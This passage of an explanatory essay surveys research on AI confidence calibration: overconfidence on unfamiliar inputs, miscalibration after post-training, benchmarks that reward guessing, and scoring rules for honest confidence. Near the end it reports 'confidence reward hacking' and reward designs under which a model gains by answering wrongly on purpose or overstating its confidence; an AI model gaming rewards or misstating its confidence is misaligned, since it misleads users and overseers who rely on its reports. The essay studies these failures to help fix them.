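Li and Hoiem report calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rather than average confidence. The confidence figures here are approximate because they assume that all of this error was overconfidence.

In these figures, confidence fell only 15% to 26% as much as accuracy did. That is worse than the 37% for untrained people on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz, and about as bad as the doctors' result on hard cases. The last column shows that when these classifiers gave answers with 99% confidence on unfamiliar images, they were wrong 5% to 9% of the time. A well-calibrated classifier would be wrong at most 1% of the time at that confidence.

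Calibration seems to worsen less when the new inputs are similar to the training data. Li and Hoiem also trained a classifier to find everyday objects in one set of photographs and tested it on a similar set that other researchers collected from the same website. Its calibration error rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

However, these experiments don't separate novelty from difficulty, because Li and Hoiem didn't include equally difficult images of familiar breeds, such as blurred ones.

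Researchers have tested whether temperature scaling, a correction learned on familiar images, still works on new ones. It divides all the labels' scores by the same number before softmax turns them into probabilities. If there are only two labels and their scores differ by 5, the higher one gets a probability of 99.3%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 92.4%.

Li and Hoiem chose the divisor using only familiar images, and the correction carried over only partly to unseen ages. It cut the error rate among the 99%-confident answers for those ages from 6.0% to 2.3%. Averaging ten separately trained classifiers, each with its own correction, reduced it to 1.0%. Such classifiers tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging them lowers confidence mainly on the unfamiliar images, where it should be lower.

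### Why a classifier can be surest about the strangest inputs

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs by weight alone. It learns that animals over 8 kg are usually dogs, and computes the probability of a dog as

1/(1 + e^(−0.5 × (weight − 8))).

The classifier gives a 10 kg animal a 73% probability of being a dog, and a 16 kg animal 98%. It would give a 500 kg horse a probability of almost 100%. Its training data included nothing like a horse, but its formula counts every extra kilogram as more evidence against a cat.

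*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of neural network is almost always highly confident on inputs far enough from its training data. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly with the input. If you keep scaling up an input, it eventually stays in one region. From there, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing, so the network's confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling can't prevent this because it only divides the scores by a constant, and the gap still grows without limit.

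The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary images, since a pixel can only be so bright. So Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, and its average confidence on new digits was 99%. On other images, where none of its ten labels was correct, its average confidence was:

- 82% on handwritten letters
- 65% on pictures of clothing
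- 49% on gray photographs of animals and vehicles
- 46% on random noise.

The classifier was less confident on images that weren't digits, and its confidence fell further as the images looked less like digits. Some confidence about letters is reasonable because an O looks like a zero. But its confidence on random noise was still 46%, when it should have given each of the ten labels 10% because noise provides no evidence for any of them.

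Hein and colleagues then trained the classifier to give all ten labels equal probability on random noise. This lowered its confidence to 10% on noise and 37% on clothing, but only to 79% on letters. People may have a similar weakness, since they seem more likely to doubt themselves when a situation looks strange than when it is new but looks normal.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found more favorable results in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. On eight datasets of images and text, a network's output usually moved toward a constant as its inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, the best guess is to give each label a probability equal to its share of the training data.

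Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network. The signals shrink further as they pass through the layers, until the output depends mostly on fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

The two results are compatible. Hein and colleagues' proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, which strengthen the classifier's internal signals, whereas rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches tend to weaken them. Kang and colleagues' result therefore seems more relevant to most of the strange images a classifier receives in practice.

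Even so, moving toward the average guess isn't always cautious. If 95% of the scans in a medical system's training data were healthy, its average guess would be that an unfamiliar scan is 95% likely to be healthy. The output may also move too little. Li and Hoiem's classifiers were less confident on unseen breeds but still much too confident.

### What post-training does to language models

Companies first train a language model to predict text, which produces a "base model". They then use human ratings or other rewards to turn it into an assistant, a stage called post-training. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested 14 post-trained models and found that most were clearly overconfident (*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*).

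Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training damages calibration. This is plausible because post-training can reward confident answers, but they didn't compare the same models before and after it. Kadavath's team had also briefly studied one post-trained model and found it poorly calibrated.

The probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the 14 models, scored 86% for discrimination, where 50% is chance. So post-training seems to distort the information in the probabilities without erasing it. The probabilities are then like the confidence ratings of the woman in Fleming and Lau's example, who said 80% whenever she was wrong.

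More accurate models discriminated better (a correlation of 0.83), but they weren't reliably better calibrated. The first result is partly expected, since discrimination suffers when a model is mostly guessing, and the least accurate model, Falcon 7B, got only 29% of the questions right.

Plaut and colleagues also used these probabilities to decide when a model should skip a question. Each model gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. They chose a cutoff for each model using 20 questions with known answers, and the model skipped any question where the probability it gave its answer was below the cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 points per 100 questions to 27. GPT-4 Turbo had fewer errors to avoid, so its score rose less, from 60 to 65.

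A cutoff like this might not work on unfamiliar questions, because the 20 sample questions came from the same sets as the rest. Discrimination can also vary between sets that are equally hard. On a test of how everyday scenes continue, the models got 58% of the questions right and discrimination was 68%. On a test about ambiguous pronouns, they got 59% right, but discrimination was 58%. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the pronoun questions were harder to judge because their writers meant them to be tricky.

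### The hard–easy effect in language models

Language models show the hard–easy effect too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, solving 59% of them. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

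One of the six sets, LifeEval, measures the effect unusually well. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts the person's age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from official US life tables, so neither a question's difficulty nor the model's score depends on when a particular person died. This avoids the problem with luck that Juslin and colleagues described.

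On the hardest version, which allowed an error of only one year, the models were 34% confident on average, but the true probability was 10%. The table shows how far confidence fell as the questions got harder. The last column is calculated from Michael and colleagues' measure of the hard–easy effect, assuming the models' guesses were close to the best possible.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Fall in confidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy |
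|---|---|---|---|
| Six chat models, average | 53% | 67% | 2.7 points |
| Five reasoning models, average | 54% | 54% | 8.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 3 (least responsive) | 53% | 80% | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (most responsive) | 54% | 57% | 9.5 points |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did far better than the others, and their confidence fell by most of the amount it should have. But difficulty is easy to see in LifeEval, since a one-year window is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A model that adjusts its confidence well here may not do so for a physics problem it can't solve.

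### Comparing models with people

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three models from 2024 with the students in Moore and Healy's experiment. They used high school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The models showed the hard–easy effect, but their confidence responded less to difficulty than the students' did.

When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an answer and its confidence together, it got 82% of the high school questions right and 49% of the expert ones, averaged across the three subjects. Its calibration errors imply that its confidence fell from about 94% to 86%, only about 23% as far as its accuracy. In Moore and Healy's experiment, students' estimates of their scores fell 88% as far as their actual scores.

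This comparison is unfair to the models. Xu and colleagues couldn't get Moore and Healy's original questions, so the students and the models took different tests. The students also estimated their score on a whole quiz, while these figures for GPT-4o come from individual multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's ratio is much closer to the 0.37 for people on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two-option questions. To find out whether people or models adjust better, researchers should give both the same questions in the same format.

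A model's measured calibration depends heavily on how researchers ask for its confidence. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, and collected its answers separately, its average calibration error on the expert questions fell from 37 points to 16. They think that producing an answer interferes with judging how likely that answer is to be right.

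They also told the models to answer as different kinds of people. The models gave lower confidence numbers as a "layman" than as an "expert", though their accuracy was similar, so the numbers partly reflected how confident such people are supposed to sound.

### Hard questions or unfamiliar ones?

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found large gaps between models' confidence and their accuracy on hard tasks. On average, the 12 models tested were overconfident by 42 points on these tasks and 20 on standard ones. One model, a version of Claude, was slightly underconfident on the standard tasks, but all 12 were overconfident on the hard ones, by 20 to 63 points.

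Calibration also depends on the type of question. In *BAS* (2026), large models had almost no calibration error on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options, every model's calibration error was between 49 and 84 points.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested models on chains of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. On hard problems, the Brier score of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B worsened from 0.04 on short chains to 0.20 on long ones. The paper describes this as a breakdown in calibration, but a fall in accuracy could explain much of the change. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 72% of the time and always reported 72% confidence would also score 0.20.

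Models also have trouble judging which questions are hard for them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and asked them to rate the difficulty of each task. They recognized the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on tasks the model had rated easy. This may be partly because a model that already fails a task can't do much worse on it, but it also means that a low difficulty rating is little assurance that the model won't be misled.

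All these tests vary difficulty or the type of question, but none compares familiar material with equally hard unfamiliar material. SimpleQA may come closest to testing unfamiliar material, if its facts appear in very few of the models' training documents. MedQA may be unusually familiar, because its questions have been public for years and some models may have seen them in training.

A better test would use questions on subjects that a model's training data barely covers, such as events after its training ended, alongside familiar questions that it gets right equally often. It would also need to include newer models, because none of the confidence tests described here covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The large gap between chat and reasoning models on LifeEval suggests that results from older models can become outdated quickly.

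### Mistakes on questions that people find easy

A task that is hard for a person may be easy for a model, and vice versa. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with questions about text and symbols.

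Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They also measured consistency rather than confidence, so a model that miscounted the mugs might have been unsure of its answer.

Still, the results suggest that asking a model the same question repeatedly could expose a mistake when its answers vary. If it counts four mugs on one try and five on the next, at least one count is wrong. If it wrongly counts five every time, it will look certain of a mistake that most people would notice at once.

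## Should an AI system be trained to match human uncertainty?

An AI system could learn when to be unsure by imitating people, or by finding out how often it is right. The main argument against imitation has three steps:

1. Confidence describes its holder's own reliability.
2. A model knows some things that people don't, and lacks some things that people know.
3. A model that copies people's confidence will therefore misjudge itself wherever its knowledge differs from theirs.

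### The argument from differing knowledge

If a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis, we learn little about how often a model would be right about similar patients. Pure chance is an exception. Everyone should be 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads, so a model could safely copy people's confidence about the coin.

People and language models can know different things. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A woman is certain of her sister's birthday even if nobody has published it, but the same model may know thousands of drug interactions that she has never heard of.

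People and models will often be unsure of the same things, because facts that few people write about also tend to be facts that few people know. The argument still holds if there are enough exceptions to matter.

Copying can go wrong in both directions. Suppose people say they are 90% sure and are right 70% of the time, and a model with the same accuracy copies their confidence. Its expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is

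0.7 × 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.25.

If the AI system had learned from its own results to say 70%, it would have scored 0.21. Saying 50% every time would have scored at least as well as copying human confidence.

Now suppose people are 60% sure on some subject where the model is right 95% of the time. If the model copies their 60% confidence, its average Brier score is 0.17 instead of 0.0475 (lower is better). It would also turn down a bet that wins $1 if it is right and loses $2 if it is wrong, even though accepting would gain it an average of 85 cents.

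The first of these errors comes from people's poor calibration, so designers could reduce it by correcting people's confidence before the model copies it. But copying can fail even when people are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about counting objects in pictures and about drug interactions:

| | Counting objects | Drug interactions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
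| People's accuracy and confidence | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model's accuracy | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Model's Brier score if it copies people | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Model's Brier score if it always says 70% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Model's Brier score if it knows its own accuracy | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The copying model does worse than a model that assigns the same confidence to everything. But the copying model's average confidence equals its average accuracy, so someone who checked only the averages would think it was well calibrated.

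### Human preferences in training

People already influence how confident models sound, because companies use human ratings in post-training. But these ratings reflect what raters like to read, which may have little to do with how unsure the raters are.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined datasets of such ratings and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Companies often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings and score a chatbot's answers automatically. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, to varying degrees.

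A preference for confident answers can do harm because such answers are not always better. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) cites research by Hosking and colleagues showing that human ratings give too much weight to how assertive an answer sounds compared with whether it is true. The paper suggests showing raters pairs of answers that sound equally assertive, so that they have to choose on other grounds.

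Models can also sound confident just by not expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People said they would rely on about 90% of answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and about 90% of answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt. When the answer began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

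That trust was often misplaced. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models from 2023 on four-option questions, usually instructing them to show how certain they were or explain their reasoning. Emphatically worded answers were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The wording therefore carried some information, but users who took it literally would have been badly misled.

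### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. A right answer typically earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

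Kalai and colleagues write that students also bluff in exams but learn to express doubt outside school, where confident mistakes are embarrassing or harmful, while models are "always in 'test-taking' mode".

This is an analogy, and Kalai and colleagues don't test how people learn to admit doubt. Experience also doesn't reliably correct overconfidence, since tournament chess players still overrated themselves after an average of almost 19 years of experience. But if people learn humility from consequences, designers could give models similar consequences without copying people's resulting level of confidence.

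Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A test can give one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, so that the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. Answering then gains 0.2 points on average when the model has an 80% chance of being right, and loses 0.2 when it has a 70% chance.

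In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how ordinary scoring can discourage an improvement. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then added a simple check in which the model answered twice and said it didn't know if the answers were inconsistent. The table shows scores with and without the check.

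| | One point per right answer | Also minus one point per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would reject the check, although it prevented many mistakes. When the questions stated a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. This happened even though the instructions told them when to abstain.

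### Questions without a single right answer

Imitating people makes the most sense when the system's task is to predict what people think. Suppose ten people read an email and seven consider it rude. There may be no fact about whether it is rude beyond what readers think, so the most useful thing a system can learn is that about 70% of readers would consider it rude.

Engineers can train an AI system to match human uncertainty by using "soft labels". If seven of ten readers find an email rude, a conventional label records only the majority view, while a soft label records 70% rude and 30% not rude. If the system has to predict how each of these ten readers will react, it gets its best Brier score by giving a 70% chance of "rude" every time. Here, matching people and learning from outcomes give the same result, because people's opinions are the outcomes.

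Ziebart's method applies a similar idea to finding objects in pictures. Detectors learn from rectangles that people drew around each object, but it isn't always clear where a rectangle should go. If a man is sitting in a car, some people will outline only the part of him they can see, and others will include his hidden legs. Ziebart told Davey that ten people would probably draw ten different rectangles. He trains detectors on these different rectangles and aims for the detectors' rectangles to overlap with people's by at least 70%.

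Davey reports that the method improved performance on one object detection task by more than 16% compared with the best method that artificially expands the training data. This is evidence that the method helps detectors find objects, but it doesn't show that their confidence falls when conditions change, which is the issue Davey's article starts with.

Disagreement among people is also a poor guide to what is new to a machine. Ten people may draw the same rectangle around a cyclist in a photograph of a rainy night, even if the detector was trained only on pictures of sunny days. Their agreement would not show that the detector should be less confident. People may also disagree about the man in the car even if the detector was trained on thousands of similar pictures.

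Soft labels can also mislead when there is a right answer. Seven out of ten people might say that an animal in a photograph is a dog, while the other three say it is a wolf. A model that can tell dogs from wolves 95% of the time shouldn't be only 70% sure just because people found the picture difficult.

### Words that people understand

Expressions of doubt also get their meaning from how people use them. If a model is 42% sure of something and calls it "possible", its user has to work out how sure the model is. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that models should imitate some of the ways people communicate uncertainty, so that users can understand them and judge when to trust them.

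Human uncertainty is hard to match when it is expressed in words, because people use the same word for different probabilities. According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

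People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. An employee may tell her manager "you might have misread this" when she is certain that he has. People hedge more when talking to someone of higher status or when the consequences are serious. A model that learned when to hedge from human conversation could learn to hedge where people are being polite as well as where they are uncertain.

Numbers avoid some of these problems, but Ulmer and colleagues don't consider them a complete solution. People often round, so "65%" may be only a rough estimate, and some listeners have trouble with percentages. A precise number from a machine can also seem more accurate than it is.

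A model can use words like "likely" as people do without being unsure of the same things. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They asked a model each question ten times and measured how often its answers contradicted one another. They then added a phrase to each answer to express its uncertainty, based on studies of what people mean by such phrases. An answer that was consistent with 60% of the others became "likely", and one that was consistent with 85% became "very likely". They then trained the model to use these phrases when it answers only once.

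They scored how well the wording matched the model's consistency from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The largest model they tested scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when simply asked to express uncertainty. After training, it scored 0.78 and did almost as well on two other sets of questions. The share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

However, if a model gives the same false answer every time, this method teaches it to say that it is certain. That wording accurately reflects the model's consistency, but it still misleads the user.

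In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had people rate the confidence expressed by thousands of hedged sentences, then trained a small program to predict such ratings. They used the program to compare the confidence expressed in a model's ordinary language directly with its accuracy. The table shows the gap between the two, called the calibration error, in percentage points for GPT-5-mini on three sets of factual questions.

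| Source of the confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 48 | 25 | 29 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 34 | 21 | 23 |
| A number the model states | 29 | 32 | 33 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 26 | 13 | 11 |

Asking the model to hedge made its wording better calibrated on all three sets. On two of them, the wording was also better calibrated than the model's stated numbers, but the numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones (discrimination of 74% and 79%, compared with 60% and 67% for the wording). So natural language can convey useful information about confidence, although some of it gets lost.

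### Should people be able to predict a model's doubts?

If a model is unsure of the same things as people, users may find it easier to guess when it will need help. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) suggest that people could then apply what they have learned from working with other people. But they also point out that people and models could cover for each other's weaknesses if their uncertainty differed.

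The earlier example shows how large this advantage could be. People got 90% of the counting questions and 50% of the drug questions right, and the model's scores were the reverse. If each one's confidence matches its accuracy, a manager can use the more confident answer and be right 90% of the time. If the model copies people's confidence instead, both will always report the same confidence. The manager will then have no reason to prefer either answer, and if she picks one at random, she will be right 70% of the time.

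A similar question is whether AI systems need human-like motives. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that less human-like motives make it harder for people to predict what a system will do in a new case. But he thinks a system can be safe without resembling people, as long as it behaves safely on the inputs it actually receives. He compares such a system to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

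His argument is about motives, but the same reasoning applies to confidence. A user needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and she can learn this from a reliable warning even if she could not have predicted it. Predictability matters more when she can't rely on the warnings, because she has to decide for herself which answers to check.

### Are human-like doubts also accurate?

Two studies have compared models' uncertainty with both people's uncertainty and the models' own accuracy. In the first, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) gave ten small models 2,998 questions from public opinion surveys. They measured people's uncertainty by how evenly respondents split between the options, and each model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities.

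For several versions of this measure, every model's uncertainty had a correlation above 0.5 with people's uncertainty. Shared opinions don't explain this, since the models chose the most popular answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 27% for random choice. The same measures also gave some indication of when the models were right on a separate exam with known answers.

A split among survey respondents doesn't mean any of them are unsure, though. If half of a country strongly supports the death penalty and the other half strongly opposes it, the group is as divided as possible while everyone is certain. A model that matched this measure would have learned which questions divide people, which is useful for predicting opinions, but not necessarily when people doubt themselves.

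The 2026 study by Moore, Roberts and colleagues is more informative because it included factual questions that people had also answered. It tested 30 models on several sets of questions, including 421 general knowledge questions that researchers had given to older adults. When these questions had four options, the models tended to be less sure where people disagreed more, with weak to moderate correlations. When the models had to write their own answers, their uncertainty was still a good guide to their accuracy, but it had almost no relationship with people's uncertainty, which was measured by how long they took to respond.

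A model can be well calibrated without having human-like doubts. When the two occur together, the difficulty of the questions may explain both. If a question is hard for everyone, people will disagree about it and a well-calibrated model will be unsure of it, even if neither has learned from the other.

The models also appeared better calibrated than the people, whose average calibration errors were between 21 and 45 points. This comparison is weak. The people never said how confident they were, so Moore and colleagues inferred it from disagreement and response times. They also measured people's errors question by question, but grouped the models' answers by confidence first. Suppose people are 70% confident on two questions, and 50% of them get one right and 90% get the other. The question-by-question error is 20 points, but if the two questions are grouped, the error is zero.

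In one study, fine-tuning models to follow instructions generally made their uncertainty on multiple-choice questions less human-like and less well calibrated. The study doesn't show that one change caused the other, so making their uncertainty more human-like again might not restore the calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The alternative is to reward a model for being right about itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a question, answer it, and state its confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

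*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The first part rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model does best by stating *p* as its confidence, which makes the second term zero. This leaves *p*², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

Other combinations can encourage strange behavior. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, but the model could instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0% confidence. The table shows the expected rewards. The logarithmic rule is another proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

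| Reward | Best answer, 50% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic rule | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the first two rewards, the model should give the wrong answer on purpose. Only the last one favors an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets in subjects such as math, science and trivia.

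| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Same, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

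The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar kinds of question, with little loss of accuracy. On the other sets, it cut the error by more than half compared with ordinary training, but the remaining error of 21 points is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

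The new reward reduced error more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its error on the other sets fell from 46 points to 39. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 26 without the instruction.

These tests probably understate the problem of novelty. The six other sets were new to this stage of training, but the model may have read about many of the facts in them when it first learned to predict text.

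Researchers have extended the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to consider a range of possible answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines rewards in which the credit for a right answer depends on stated confidence, and reports that "confidence reward hacking" occurs in practical datasets.

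Using a proper scoring rule in part of the reward doesn't guarantee that the whole reward encourages honesty. Suppose a right answer earns *q* points instead of one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence, and the Brier penalty stays the same. If *p* is the model's chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* is 1.5 times *p*, so a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by saying 90%.

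None of these studies used unfamiliar questions to compare a model trained to imitate human confidence with one trained to learn from outcomes. The model trained on outcomes should do better because people and models know different things, but that reasoning doesn't show how much better.

A model can also learn only from outcomes that are known. It can check its answers to millions of math problems, but it can't yet check a prediction about whether a new policy will work over the next 30 years. On such questions, human judgment may be some of the best evidence available, but the model could still treat people's confidence as evidence instead of a target. If experts who said they were 90% sure had been right 70% of the time on settled questions, the model could start out about 70% sure when they said 90%, then adjust for anything it knew that they didn't.

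## Should an AI system be more cautious in new situations than its probabilities require?

An AI system can report honest probabilities and still act cautiously. A hiker might put the chance that a mushroom is poisonous at 5% and still leave it alone, because poisoning is much worse than missing a snack. If she said 50% to scare herself off, she would mislead anyone who relied on her estimate. An AI system that exaggerated its doubts to make itself cautious would mislead people too, and it would do worse under scoring rules that reward honest probabilities.

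A hiker who weighs each outcome by its probability will already decide not to eat an unfamiliar mushroom, so she doesn't need a special rule for new situations. Anyone who wants AI systems to be more cautious than this calculation requires has to explain why it isn't enough.

### When a mistake can't be undone

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients. Once deployed, it finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and nothing in the robot's training shows which. Designers could add vases to the training data, but they can't include every object the robot might encounter.

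Suppose the robot is 90% sure that nobody wants the vase. Knocking it aside saves time worth $1 if the robot is right and does $5 of damage if it is wrong, for an average gain of 40 cents. Asking the owner first takes time worth 20 cents, but the robot then knocks the vase aside only if the owner doesn't want it, for an average gain of 70 cents (0.9 × $1 − $0.20). So it should ask, even though it is fairly sure and acting immediately would also produce a gain on average. The robot's actual probabilities justify this much caution, as long as it counts asking as one of its options.

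Asking matters less when mistakes are easy to fix. If the vase were made of rubber, the robot could knock it over, see how the owner reacted, and pick it up again. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on this kind of trial and error. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows how trial and error can fail. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and after that it can't switch.

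### Subtracting for uncertainty

One cautious rule scores each option by its expected value minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The standard deviation here measures how unsure the system is of that value. The table shows the scores for a familiar option and a new one when the multiple is one.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| New option | 14 | 6 | 8 |
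| New option after a safe trial | 13 | 1 | 12 |

A system that compared only the means would choose the new option immediately. The cautious system chooses the familiar option at first, then switches to the new one after the trial. The trial slightly lowered the new option's estimated mean, but it also removed most of the uncertainty.

Before the trial, the familiar option scores higher with any multiple above 0.8. In his LessWrong comment recommending this approach, Dearnaley suggests a multiple of five as a rule of thumb. With that multiple, the familiar option scores 5, and the new one scores −16 before the trial and 8 after it.

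The trial could also have gone badly. If the system's beliefs follow a bell curve, there is about a 75% chance that a trial this informative will leave the new option with a mean above 10. Choosing the better option after the trial is worth 14.9 on average, compared with 14 for taking the new option immediately. So even a system that isn't cautious about uncertainty should run the trial if doing so uses up less than about 0.9 in value. The cautious system gains much more from the trial because it would otherwise choose the option worth 10.

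Unlike people's dislike of unknown odds, this rule doesn't depend on whether a familiar option is in view. Its serious weakness is that the system has to know how unsure it should be. If it fails to notice that the option is new and puts the standard deviation at 1 instead of 6, the new option scores 13 and the system goes ahead. Image classifiers make a similar mistake when they are too confident about breeds they haven't seen.

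### The optimizer's curse

There is also a statistical reason to distrust the option that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favors those that are too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes an example in which every option has a true value of 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 it averages about 2, and with 1,000 it would average about 3.2. An AI system that searches through thousands of plans could therefore pick one that turns out much worse than it estimated.

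The curse favors unfamiliar options because estimates of them tend to have larger errors. A comment under the post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors make their labels range from 36 to 60. The tenth holds 50 and is labeled accurately. Someone who chooses the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to use Bayes' rule to move each estimate toward what is typical. If similar plans have an average value of *a*, their true values have a standard deviation of *s*, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of *e*, the corrected estimate is

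*a* + (estimate − *a*) × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

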